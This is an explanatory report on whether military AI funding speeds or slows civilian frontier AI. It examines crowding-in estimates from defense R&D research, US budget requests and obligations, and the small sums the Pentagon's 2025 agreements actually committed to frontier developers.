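# Does military AI funding speed or slow civilian frontier AI?

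## The question and the economics it rests on

Military AI funding is money that governments spend on artificial intelligence for their armed forces, through research contracts, purchases, loans or equity stakes in companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building the next ones, most of which private companies do. Whether military funding speeds or slows civilian frontier AI is a recent version of an old question in economics, since governments have long paid for research with military aims. Supporters of defense research (research and development that a military budget pays for, whoever performs it) point to jet engines, radar, semiconductors, GPS and the internet. Critics reply that secrecy keeps the results from civilian firms, and that military projects may displace research the firms would have done anyway. *The Intellectual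 Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found plenty of anecdotes on both sides but little systematic measurement.

### Pace, direction and safety

Military funding could change how soon a given capability arrives (pace), which capabilities companies work on (direction), and how much weight developers give to avoiding harm (safety). It could affect each differently. A contract might move a hundred engineers to target recognition without changing the date of the next model. A military buyer that insists on long testing might delay a model but make it more reliable.

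Funding speeds the frontier if some capability, such as doing a month of a programmer's work unaided, arrives earlier than it would have without the funding, and slows it if the capability arrives later. A rise in research spending does not show which has happened, because more spending does not always mean more research. Moretti and colleagues point out that if the number of qualified researchers cannot grow in the short run, extra money may simply raise their pay.

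"Without the funding" is also ambiguous. The government might have left the money with taxpayers, spent it on civilian research, or bought more ships. The same AI contract could speed frontier AI compared with buying ships but slow it compared with funding a university computing center. Economists usually estimate the effect of increasing defense research while holding everything else constant, including taxes. That is a sensible baseline for estimating what the money does, but it slightly overstates the benefit. In their summary for the economics site VoxEU, Moretti and coauthors acknowledge that the money must come from higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, so the final effect on productivity is almost certainly smaller than their estimate. They also did not compare defense research with other kinds of public research, which a finance minister would want to know when deciding what to fund.

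Rival governments also complicate the baseline. If one country's military research spending leads another to fund its own, the effect economists observe includes the second country's response.

### What one contract can do

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, each costing $1 million a year. Ninety work on its next general-purpose model and ten on image recognition. A defense ministry offers the company $10 million for a year of research on recognizing objects in drone footage. Here are five things that could happen.

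| Outcome | Company's own spending | Total spending | Researchers on the general-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the contract | $100 million | $100 million | 90 |
| The company hires ten more people for the drone work | $100 million | $110 million | 90 |
| The contract also pays for computers that make a shelved project worthwhile, and the company adds five people at its own expense | $105 million | $115 million | 95 |
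| The company bills the ministry for image work it had planned anyway, and keeps the savings | $90 million | $100 million | 90 |
| There is nobody left to hire, so salaries rise by a tenth | $100 million | $110 million | about 81 |
| The company hires ten people and also moves twenty of its own to drones, hoping for a bigger contract | $100 million | $110 million | 70 |

Economists call the case of the shelved project crowding in: public research money leads companies to spend more of their own money on research. The billing case is crowding out, in which companies spend less of their own. The hiring shortage is crowding out too, because the ministry's project takes people from the company's, although the company's accounts show no change. (At $1.1 million each, the company's $100 million pays for about 91 researchers. If it keeps ten on images, about 81 remain for the model.)

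The spending columns are the same for plain hiring, the salary rise and the move to drones, but the last column ranges from 90 down to 70. Most of the evidence on defense research consists of spending figures, which alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Companies can also easily move money internally. If the firm that billed the ministry had put its savings into the general-purpose model, the military would in effect have unknowingly paid for ten more people to work on it.

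An elasticity measures such responses as the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Moretti and colleagues, for example, put the elasticity of private research to public research at about 0.5, so ten percent more public money brings about five percent more private money. The effect in dollars depends heavily on who was spending more to begin with. If companies spend $100 million and the government $10 million, an extra $1 million of public money brings in $5 million of private money. If the government spends $100 million and companies $10 million, an extra $10 million of public money brings in only $500,000. Frontier AI looks much more like the first case, so an elasticity taken from an industry where the government funds a large share of the research can give an implausibly large answer for AI.

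The table also leaves out effects on everyone except the company. A spillover is a benefit of research to people or firms that did not pay for it, as when a rival reads about the drone method and uses it in a medical scanner. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, treat spillovers as the main economic argument for public support of research. They cite an estimate, based on three decades of American company data, that research returns about 60 percent to society and about 15 percent to the firm that pays for it. They also describe an opposite effect, in which a company may spend heavily on a product barely better than its rival's, such as a "me too" drug, and take the rival's customers while leaving society hardly better off.

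### How a company decides

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a survey of 35 years of statistical work, offer a simple model of the choice behind the table. A company ranks its possible research projects by expected return and works down the list. As its research spending R grows, the return on the next project falls. The cost of money rises, because the company uses up its own profits and has to turn to lenders and shareholders. It stops where the two meet:

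return on the next project (R, X) = cost of the next dollar (R, Z)

X stands for whatever changes the returns: technological opportunities, demand, and how much of the benefit the company can keep. Z stands for whatever changes the cost of money, such as taxes, subsidies and the mood of investors.

A public contract affects private investment by changing its returns or the cost of funding it. The contract can raise returns by training staff, paying for equipment that later projects share, or signaling that the government will buy the product. It can lower the cost of funding if lenders take the award as a sign of quality, which matters most for small firms. But the contract may pay for work the company would have funded itself to win a later order. Companies that lost the competition may leave the field because they expect the winner to reach the market first. A large program also bids up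 the price of researchers and equipment, which lowers the return on every private project that needs them.

Theory alone does not settle whether the net effect is positive or negative. David and colleagues list conditions that favor crowding in: the public sector uses a small share of all research inputs, the supply of researchers responds readily to pay, public funding comes more through grants than contracts, and returns fall only slowly as private research expands. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first condition. It is much less clear that the supply of people who can design and train the largest models can grow readily within a year or two, whether through higher pay or anything else.

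### Research, development and procurement

Defense budgets pay for very different activities under the name of research. National statistical offices use the standard definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). Basic research, such as developing a theory of why large neural networks generalize, seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a practical aim, such as finding out whether a vision model can detect camouflaged objects. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make or improve a product, for example by getting that vision model to run on a drone's small computer. Procurement is the purchase of finished goods and services, such as drones or chatbot subscriptions.

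The OECD also applies a test of novelty. Adapting or customizing available knowledge does not count as research unless it attempts to advance the state of the art. Installing a commercial language model on a classified network would usually fail that test, however large the contract. The sale can still affect the frontier, since the company may spend the revenue on its next model, but the same is true of any other sale. The types of R&D also do not follow a fixed order. Development work can raise questions for basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a product.

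Economists expect the types of research to differ in their effects. In the lecture slides *Innovation policy*, Williams (2024) gives the classic argument that basic research spills over more because its applications are hard to predict and the researcher often cannot patent it quickly. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) traced changes in American research budgets since the Second World War. They found that increases for defense went mostly to development and product improvement, with businesses doing more of the work, while increases for civilian agencies went relatively more to basic research. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that this difference, along with secrecy, may help explain why benefits from defense research are harder to detect.

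The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) sorts its research budget into numbered categories that roughly follow this scale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), basic research, applied research and advanced technology development together received 13 percent of the money in fiscal 2025. The largest share, 37 percent, went to upgrading systems already in the field or approved for full production. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that the US national accounts, on which economists rely, mostly record this spending as equipment rather than research. Anyone comparing a headline figure for military AI research with a frontier developer's spending should first check what the figure includes.

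### The routes from military money to the frontier

Military funding can affect civilian AI in several ways at once. It can pay for knowledge, training and equipment that civilian projects then share. Military projects can also compete with civilian ones for researchers, chips and public funds. Contracts can give a company revenue and access to government data that it could not get elsewhere, on terms that may or may not allow civilian use. Secrecy can keep useful results from other researchers. Funders can draw people toward military topics by choosing what to pay for. Military buyers can also set conditions on testing or permitted uses that change how a developer handles risk.

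### Why the obvious comparison misleads

It is easy to check whether private research rises where public research does, but such a correlation is weak evidence that either caused the other. Both have surely risen in AI, since governments and investors have put a lot of money into the field. David and colleagues explain that public and private funders both respond to technological opportunity. Fiber optics and gene splicing, for example, attracted both kinds of money because each had become promising. Fieldhouse and Mertens raise a similar worry about productivity, since governments may fund young technologies that would have raised it without government funding. If a general and an investor both decide to fund AI after seeing the same model demonstration, military spending could appear to lead to private investment that would have happened anyway.

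The same difficulty arises with individual companies. Skilled firms win more contracts and also spend more of their own money on research. Some do research to qualify for a contract, so their spending rises before the award and the award seems to have no effect.

A simple correlation can also understate the effect of public funding on private research. If a government props up struggling industries, its spending will rise just as private research falls, so funding that increases private research will appear to displace it. Moretti and colleagues found a larger effect after correcting for such problems than the simple correlation showed. They took this as a possible sign that governments had favored struggling industries, though errors in the data could produce the same pattern.

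Threats also make it harder to isolate the effect of military research funding. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government raised military research spending. Aircraft makers could also expect to sell more military planes, which gave them a reason to do more research of their own even without a research contract.

### Using wars as experiments

An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that helps separate causation from correlation. It must affect the suspected cause (here, public research money) and be connected to the outcome (private research) only through that cause. Military budgets are attractive instruments because they change with wars, elections and events like the end of the Cold War, which have little to do with the prospects of, say, the electronics industry.

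A national budget changes for all industries at once, though, so it gives no contrast between them. The contrast comes from exposure. Aerospace always depends on military money far more than textiles do, so the same swing hits it harder. Moretti and colleagues multiplied the two:

predicted defense research in an industry = the industry's usual share × the national defense research budget

The shares are based on earlier American and French figures so that a government's decision to favor one of its own industries would not bias the prediction.

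Suppose a country adds $1 billion to defense research after an attack, and aerospace usually gets 40 percent of such money and textiles 1 percent. The formula predicts $400 million more for aerospace and $10 million more for textiles. Public research actually rises by $300 million more in aerospace than in textiles, because the government trims some other aerospace grants. Private research rises by $150 million more in aerospace than in textiles. Dividing 150 by 300 gives 50 cents of added private research for each added public dollar. The calculation uses only the part of public spending that follows from the national change in defense research, and leaves out whatever officials gave aerospace because it looked promising or weak. Real studies first subtract each industry's normal level of research, then do this calculation across many industries and years together.

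The VoxEU summary illustrates the idea with American aerospace and information technology. Before September 2001, private research in these industries showed no distinct trend compared with industries that depended less on the military. Afterward it rose quickly relative to them. *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?* (Pallante, Russo and Roventini, 2023) applies the same logic to American states, which differ in how strongly a national change in military research affects them.

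*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) explains that this kind of design works if the shocks are numerous and as good as random, or if industries with high and low exposure would have followed similar trends without the shocks. The first condition is hard to meet with wars and military buildups because there are few of them, and a few shocks can coincide with something else by chance, however many industries or firms the dataset contains.

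Expected plane sales also remain a threat to the result, because the attack could have increased private research by leading firms to expect those sales. Moretti and colleagues tested for this using military spending on wages and on purchases other than research, which should reflect demand for military goods without paying for any research. If demand were driving the result, this spending should also predict private research, but it did not. The economists still do not rule out demand entirely.

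Even a valid instrument measures only the effect of the funding that the shocks changed. In these data, aerospace generally received the most money, and the OECD figures end in 2009, well before any company was training a frontier language model.

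## How much military money reaches frontier developers

The relevance of these estimates to AI depends first on how much military money frontier developers receive. Published figures range from about $2 million to more than $90 billion, largely because they describe different stages of spending. Each year the president requests money for the Pentagon. Congress then appropriates some of it, which gives officials permission to spend. Officials obligate the money when they sign contracts that commit the government to pay, and the Treasury pays as contractors deliver. Many contracts also have a ceiling, the most officials may order under them. The government owes nothing for the part of a ceiling it has not obligated.

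### The Pentagon's requests

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was the first to list autonomy and AI as a separate item, at $13.4 billion. Of that, about $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, about $2.6 billion for ground, surface and underwater vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software and for making the vehicles work together. The remaining $200 million or so was for AI and automation that did not belong to any vehicle. Congress votes on money by each military service's accounts, not by theme, so there is no single appropriated sum to compare with the $13.4 billion.

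For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its office for drones and autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said reconciliation money suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology because officials would have more freedom over when to commit it.

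The Pentagon classed the whole $54.6 billion as research and development, a label that is looser than the OECD's definition of research. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure and resources, told reporters that the group can also buy equipment with research money, though it would not usually buy a large batch of one item. Counting the full $54.6 billion as defense research would therefore include an unknown number of drone purchases.

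### What Congress had done by early December 2026

Congress had not passed a full-year defense budget, and neither chamber's draft came close to the request. The House Appropriations Committee released its bill in June. It contained $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The committee approved the bill 34 to 27 on June 24 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill*).

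The Senate's version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), came five months later as a committee draft in mid-November. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an "additional" $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group would get $4 billion if that money comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, and $3 billion otherwise. Either amount would be a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted but more than 13 times what the group had the year before.

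The rest of the request is unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators had already voiced doubts in June. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and a reconciliation bill needs a majority in both chambers.

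In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, appropriators also object that one-time money undercuts the stable signals that lead companies to invest in their own research and production. On this argument, one-time money crowds in less private investment, because a firm that expects a program to end in a year has less reason to add researchers at its own expense. They add that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it, so money from even a successful reconciliation bill would have reached contractors slowly.

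The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that negotiators had still not settled a full-year defense figure. A stopgap generally holds agencies at existing funding levels (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House had asked for extra defense money in the next one. Without it, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would stay at roughly its existing level of $225.9 million a year. On December 8 House appropriators proposed another stopgap, packaged with full-year budgets for the legislative branch and for military construction and veterans, but not with the main defense bill (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026).

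### What the budget lines buy

Most of the money reported as military AI and autonomy funding is for machines. The obvious recipients are drone makers, missile companies and the traditional contractors that build uncrewed aircraft. Their products need software that can navigate without a satellite signal or identify a vehicle in a video feed, often on a small onboard computer, and a firm can build that software without training a frontier model. Frontier developers could more plausibly sell what Hurst called orchestration tools, the software that coordinates many drones at once. The Pentagon has not published how much of the $54.6 billion it meant for such software.

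Subscriptions to chatbots and other AI software mostly come from a different part of the budget. Commands usually buy them with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). AI subscriptions are somewhere in the $335.3 billion that the House bill has for operations and maintenance. Lackey adds that the war with Iran had drained these accounts, and that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June had no dedicated money for AI software, the nearest item being $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from a dedicated budget line, but the accounting point does not depend on that.

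A developer may also earn little from a model that soldiers use heavily. In August 2025, GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI was offering ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year (GSA, 2025). GSA later announced discounted pricing based on use. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It is unclear how much the Pentagon pays for these services, and the number of people with access is a poor way to estimate the amount.

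DARPA, the Pentagon agency for long-range research, funds the defense work most similar to the research economists have studied. Its budget was roughly $4 billion a year in the mid-2020s, and so many of its programs involve AI that any figure for its AI spending depends on what one counts. DARPA programs do not always pay frontier developers. In the agency's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave contestants free use of their models to find and repair software flaws.

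Proposed funding for loans is growing faster than for anything except drones. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon requested almost $20.2 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to manufacturers of critical technologies, up from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. All but $216 million of the request depended on the same reconciliation bill. The House draft instead had $2.9 billion for a group of industrial programs that includes the office. Because companies must repay the loans, their benefit is easier or cheaper borrowing, which is worth much less than the sum lent. A loan to a chip or component maker could eventually make computing cheaper for AI developers, but the developers would not record it as military revenue.

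The government has also taken equity stakes in suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a company that mines and processes rare earths for magnets. A month later the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly with money from a program to manufacture chips for the military. Neither investment paid for training a frontier model.

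### The agreements of 2025

The clearest direct payments to frontier developers come from four agreements that the Pentagon signed in the summer of 2025. OpenAI signed in June. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four companies (CDAO, 2025). News reports often treated the combined ceilings as $800 million of military funding.

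In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to develop prototypes, which later became the basis of AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to combat. The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The work they describe is closer to joint development than to a simple software sale, so some of it may pass the OECD's novelty test for research.

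At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company. Nine months later, OpenAI's total was still $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record as of March 31, 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) had noted the gap between the obligation and the headline value when OpenAI's award was announced. It added that other big technology contracts often spread their headline values over many years, while OpenAI's project was due to finish in about one. That schedule made it reasonable to expect the rest of the money soon, but by March 2026 officials had extended the end date to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by only one dollar.

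The records for the other three companies are older. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows the same $1,999,998 for Anthropic in August 2025. HigherGov has a matching entry for the agreement numbered just before it, which the award notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) confirms is Google's. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) lists identical terms for AIQ Phase LLC. By elimination, this must be the award that the Pentagon announced as xAI's. Together the four companies received commitments of about $8 million, or 1 percent of the ceilings. The Pentagon later amended the agreements and may have added money to the three for which no 2026 total is available. It cancelled Anthropic's agreement in early 2026 in a dispute over contract terms.

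OpenAI's largest known military award by money obligated is a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command from October 2025. HigherGov lists it as being for "AI platform training" and fully obligated at the start. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, pointed out that it was about 75 percent larger than the sum obligated under the better-known $200 million deal. Poulson explains that few people noticed it because the Pentagon likes to buy AI through "other transaction agreements". These contracts fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules and do not have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site.

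Adding the Cyber Command award brings the known total to about $11.5 million. The true total is probably higher. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to use models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, on classified systems (Financial Radars, *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, 2026). By September it planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The replacements' earnings from that work are unknown.

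Military money can also reach developers through other companies. Poulson notes that Anthropic's models supported Maven, a military targeting system run by the data company Palantir, during the war with Iran. In an arrangement like this, the Pentagon pays the contractor, and the contractor or a cloud company pays the developer to use the model. Federal records then show the payment to Palantir but not the developer's share.

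### Why "potential value" is not spending

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) report a much larger figure in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution. They collected 1,743 federal contracts, dated September 2023 to March 2026, whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, including $90.7 billion from the Pentagon. The government had obligated $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential value.

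Potential value is what the government would pay if it used every option and placed every order that a contract allows. Suppose the Pentagon hires a company for one year at $10 million and can renew four times at the same price. The potential value is $50 million on the first day, though the government has committed only $10 million and may never renew. Other contracts price each order separately and may have a ceiling of $1 billion before the government has ordered anything. Denford and colleagues found that these contracts make up the largest share of the potential value. When several companies compete for orders under one shared ceiling, a database may also list the full ceiling for each company, so adding up the entries counts the same money several times.

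The OpenAI record lists a "potential award" of $2.0 million, while the $200 million ceiling appears only in the Pentagon's announcement. A researcher who relied on the database field would miss 99 percent of that ceiling, though in this case the database figure is closer to the money spent.

The $7.2 billion is a better measure, but it covers 31 months of contracts across the whole federal government, not just the military. That comes to about $2.8 billion a year. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose 966 percent from their previous analysis, but that analysis covered only about 20 months. Per month, obligations grew about sevenfold rather than nearly elevenfold. The search also includes any contract with AI in its description, however small a part AI plays, and misses model subscriptions that officials bought under a general software contract. Most of the money may not have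 gone to frontier developers, since Denford and colleagues found that large, established vendors dominated. Earlier examples included Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture.

### Next to private money

Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting that Poulson cites. At the March rate, the company took in $2 million in just under an hour, and the full $200 million contract ceiling would have equaled about four days of revenue. Fortune (2026) made a similar comparison when the Pentagon cancelled the contract, and concluded that the loss would do little damage by itself. The larger threat was that other customers might have to stop using Anthropic's models, which would put far more money at risk than the contract was worth.

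Research spending is a better measure of the pace of frontier work than revenue, but developers disclose it less often. OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion, according to financial figures that The Information obtained. The company's two known military awards, which total $5.5 million, would have covered less than four hours of that research and development spending. Its costs have very likely grown since, so the awards would now cover an even smaller share.

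The large cloud companies, which build the data centers where most frontier models train and run, spend far more than the $54.6 billion requested for drones. In early 2026 Amazon told investors it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Amazon's plan alone was about as large as the $203 billion that the Senate committee proposed for all Pentagon research, development and testing in fiscal 2027. Some of the companies' money goes to warehouses and ordinary computing, so these totals overstate their spending on AI. Even so, the full drone request would equal only about a tenth of the three plans combined.

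These comparisons cover direct payments and leave out the hope of larger orders and the competition for engineers. Estimating how much either could change the pace of frontier AI requires a separate calculation, which has to start from direct funding in the millions, not the $800 million announced.

### China and Europe

China publishes a total defense budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan ($246 billion) for 2025, but no figure for AI. The best-known outside estimate, published in 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. It is based on military purchasing records from 2020, covers only purchases the military had made public, and predates the current generation of language models. Chinese AI companies can also benefit from local subsidies, state investment funds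 and public computing centers that serve both civilian and military aims. The total could vary several-fold depending on how much of this support is counted as military AI funding.

European figures are more open but just as hard to break down. The European Defence Agency put EU members' spending on defense research and development at €13 billion in 2024, out of €343 billion in total defense spending. These figures exclude Britain and do not separate AI from aircraft, sensors or ammunition. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research projects, adds roughly €1 billion a year across all technologies. The most direct link to a frontier developer is in France, where the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI in January 2026 without publishing its value. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so even a published maximum, like the American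 ceilings, would not show how much was actually spent.

### From request to developer

The table shows the main American sums at each stage. "Unknown" means no reliable public total is available. The last column lists commitments to pay, which may exceed the cash paid so far.

| Program or contract | Requested | Appropriated | Obligated | Known to reach frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
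| AI and autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | No single total | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 | Unknown | $225.9 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | No full-year sum; House draft $1 billion, Senate draft $3 billion or $4 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Office of Strategic Capital loans, fiscal 2027 | $20.2 billion | No full-year sum | Unknown | Unknown |
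| Four agreements of 2025 (ceilings of $800 million) | No separate request | No separate sum | About $8 million at signing | About $8 million |
| Cyber Command agreement with OpenAI | No separate request | No separate sum | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Classified-network agreements of May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| All federal AI contracts in the Brookings analysis (potential value $91.8 billion) | No single total | No single total | $7.2 billion over 31 months | Unknown |

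## Whether defense research raises private research

A few million dollars of military money could still matter to frontier AI if each dollar led companies to spend several more of their own. The main evidence that defense research can do this is *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, which Moretti and colleagues first released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2025. They report that when government-funded research in an industry or company rises by 10 percent, private research there rises by 5 to 6 percent on average. This estimate has not changed since their August 2020 working paper, which gives the detailed calculations.

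### Why companies might add money of their own

One possible reason is that military and civilian projects share fixed costs. Suppose a wind tunnel costs $50 million, and a civilian aircraft design would make a $30 million profit before counting the tunnel. The company would not build the tunnel for that design alone. But if a military contract pays for the tunnel, the company can profit by spending its own money on the civilian design.

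Knowledge may also spread within an industry. A company that hires engineers from a competitor's military project may do more research because its own becomes more productive, or less because it can copy the project's results.

The last reason is that a defense contract gives a company cash that it could not have borrowed. Research is risky, and a company usually knows more about its prospects than a lender does, so good projects can go unfunded.

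These explanations predict different patterns. If shared fixed costs explain the extra spending, it should appear at the company with the contract. If knowledge spreads, spending should rise at other companies too. Credit relief should matter most to firms short of cash, and hardly at all to one that investors are eager to fund. Moretti and colleagues do not separate the three explanations. Their one weak clue against the credit explanation is that French companies smaller than their industry's median seemed to add less of their own money than larger ones did. Those estimates are imprecise and do not correct for governments choosing which companies to support.

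### The industry data and the equation

The larger of the two datasets covers 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. It has many gaps, and the preferred estimate uses 4,459 of the 15,548 possible combinations of country, industry and year. Private research here means research that businesses both carry out and pay for. Public research means research that businesses carry out with government money, such as work under a military contract. It excludes research done by universities and government laboratories.

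The economists estimate this equation, where i is the industry, k the country and t the year:

ln R(i,k,t) = α ln S(i,k,t−1) + β ln Y(i,k,t) + λ X(k,t) + d(i,k) + d(i,t) + error

R is private research, S is public research in the previous year, and Y is the industry's output. X contains national conditions, including GDP and a steady trend for each country. The constant d(i,k) for each industry in each country accounts for lasting differences, such as French aerospace always doing more research than French textiles. The constant d(i,t) for each industry in each year accounts for worldwide changes in an industry, such as a slump in telecommunications.

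The remaining, fairly narrow question is whether French aerospace companies spent unusually large amounts of their own money on research the year after they received unusually large research funding, compared with their own past and with aerospace elsewhere. Because both quantities are in logarithms, α is the elasticity.

Moretti and colleagues use predicted defense research as their instrumental variable. They base the prediction on industry shares that they call fixed, though in the OECD data the shares are only roughly so. Each country's shares are a mix of the previous year's American and French shares, weighted by how closely its patents resemble those of the two countries. The American shares stay constant only after 2003. Before then, the shares could have responded to how well an industry was doing, although only a change common to the United States, France and the country in question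 would bias the result.

### The estimate and its precision

The simple correlation gives an elasticity of roughly 0.16. Using the instrument raises it to 0.518, the economists' preferred estimate, with a standard error of 0.204 and a conventional 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.92. The data are good evidence against crowding out in these industries, but they are consistent with either a small positive effect or a very large one.

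The instrument is also moderately strong at best. A 10 percent rise in predicted defense research goes with a rise of only about 1 percent in public research. The F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts public research, is between 10 and 15 in the main versions, and economists have traditionally treated anything under 10 as too weak to trust.

The preferred estimate rose from 0.43 in the first version to 0.52 in a later one, but the difference is not important given the width of the interval. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2019) summarized the first version as 4.3 percent more private research for every 10 percent more public investment in defense research.

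### From percentages to dollars

A more serious mistake is to read the elasticity as an amount of money. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) announced that every dollar of government-funded defense research leads to an additional 52 cents of private research. That would be true only in an industry where companies and the government spend equal amounts. Moretti and colleagues' own conversions in the 2020 paper vary almost tenfold:

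| Setting | Elasticity | Extra private research per extra $1 or €1 of public research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average across the OECD data | 0.518 | About $6 |
| United States, if grants replaced the federal research tax credit | About 0.5 | About $1.70 |
| US aerospace products and parts, 2002 | 0.518 | About $0.64 |
| Average across the French companies | 0.119 | About €0.85 |

The $6 figure implies that private research is, on average, nearly 12 times as large as public research. In American aerospace in 2002, private research was only about 1.2 times as large.

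In 2002 the US government paid for $4,306 million of research in the aerospace industry, of which $3,026 million, or 70 percent, was for defense. Companies spent $5,349 million of their own. Moretti and colleagues multiply 70 percent by 0.518 and conclude that 36 percent of the companies' spending, or $1,948 million, would not have happened without the defense money.

This calculation extends an elasticity, which describes small changes, in a straight line to a 70 percent cut. If the elasticity stayed constant instead, as the equation assumes, private research would fall by about 47 percent, or $2.5 billion. Neither figure comes from observing an industry that lost most of its public research money. Their estimate that private research across the whole US economy is $85 billion higher than it would be with no defense research is also an extrapolation, because American defense research fell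 by almost half as a share of GDP after the Cold War but never came close to zero.

### French companies

The second dataset follows French companies from 1980 to 2015. Unlike the OECD figures, it shows which companies received public money and how much of it came from the armed forces ministry. The usable sample has about 12,500 companies, observed for six and a half years on average. Companies in the full survey did €833 billion of research, of which €87 billion was publicly funded, including €57 billion for defense. Only 115 of the more than 7,500 software and data companies received a defense research subsidy at any point in the 36 years.

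Here the economists compare each company with itself over time. They predict its funding by multiplying the usual defense share of its narrow industry by the defense subsidies to the broader industry, excluding the company's own. They find that a 10 percent rise in a company's research subsidies raises its private research by 1.2 percent the next year. For narrowly defined French industries, the increase is about 3.5 percent.

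Moretti and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger across industries than across companies because knowledge spreads and rivals also increase their research. That may be right, but the company estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Its elasticity is 0.119 with a standard error of 0.069, so it is not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level. The elasticity for all subsidies should be larger than the one for defense subsidies, because ten percent of all subsidies is more money. It is larger across industries (0.346 against 0.150) but, oddly, smaller across companies (0.119 against 0.374). The French data make large-scale displacement unlikely, but they give little indication of how strong the crowding in is.

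### What if defense-heavy industries differ in other ways?

Aerospace differs from textiles in many ways besides its dependence on the military. The constants in the equation remove lasting differences, as well as changes that affect an industry in every country at once. They don't remove anything that affects aerospace in one country just as that country's defense budget changes, which could bias the estimate.

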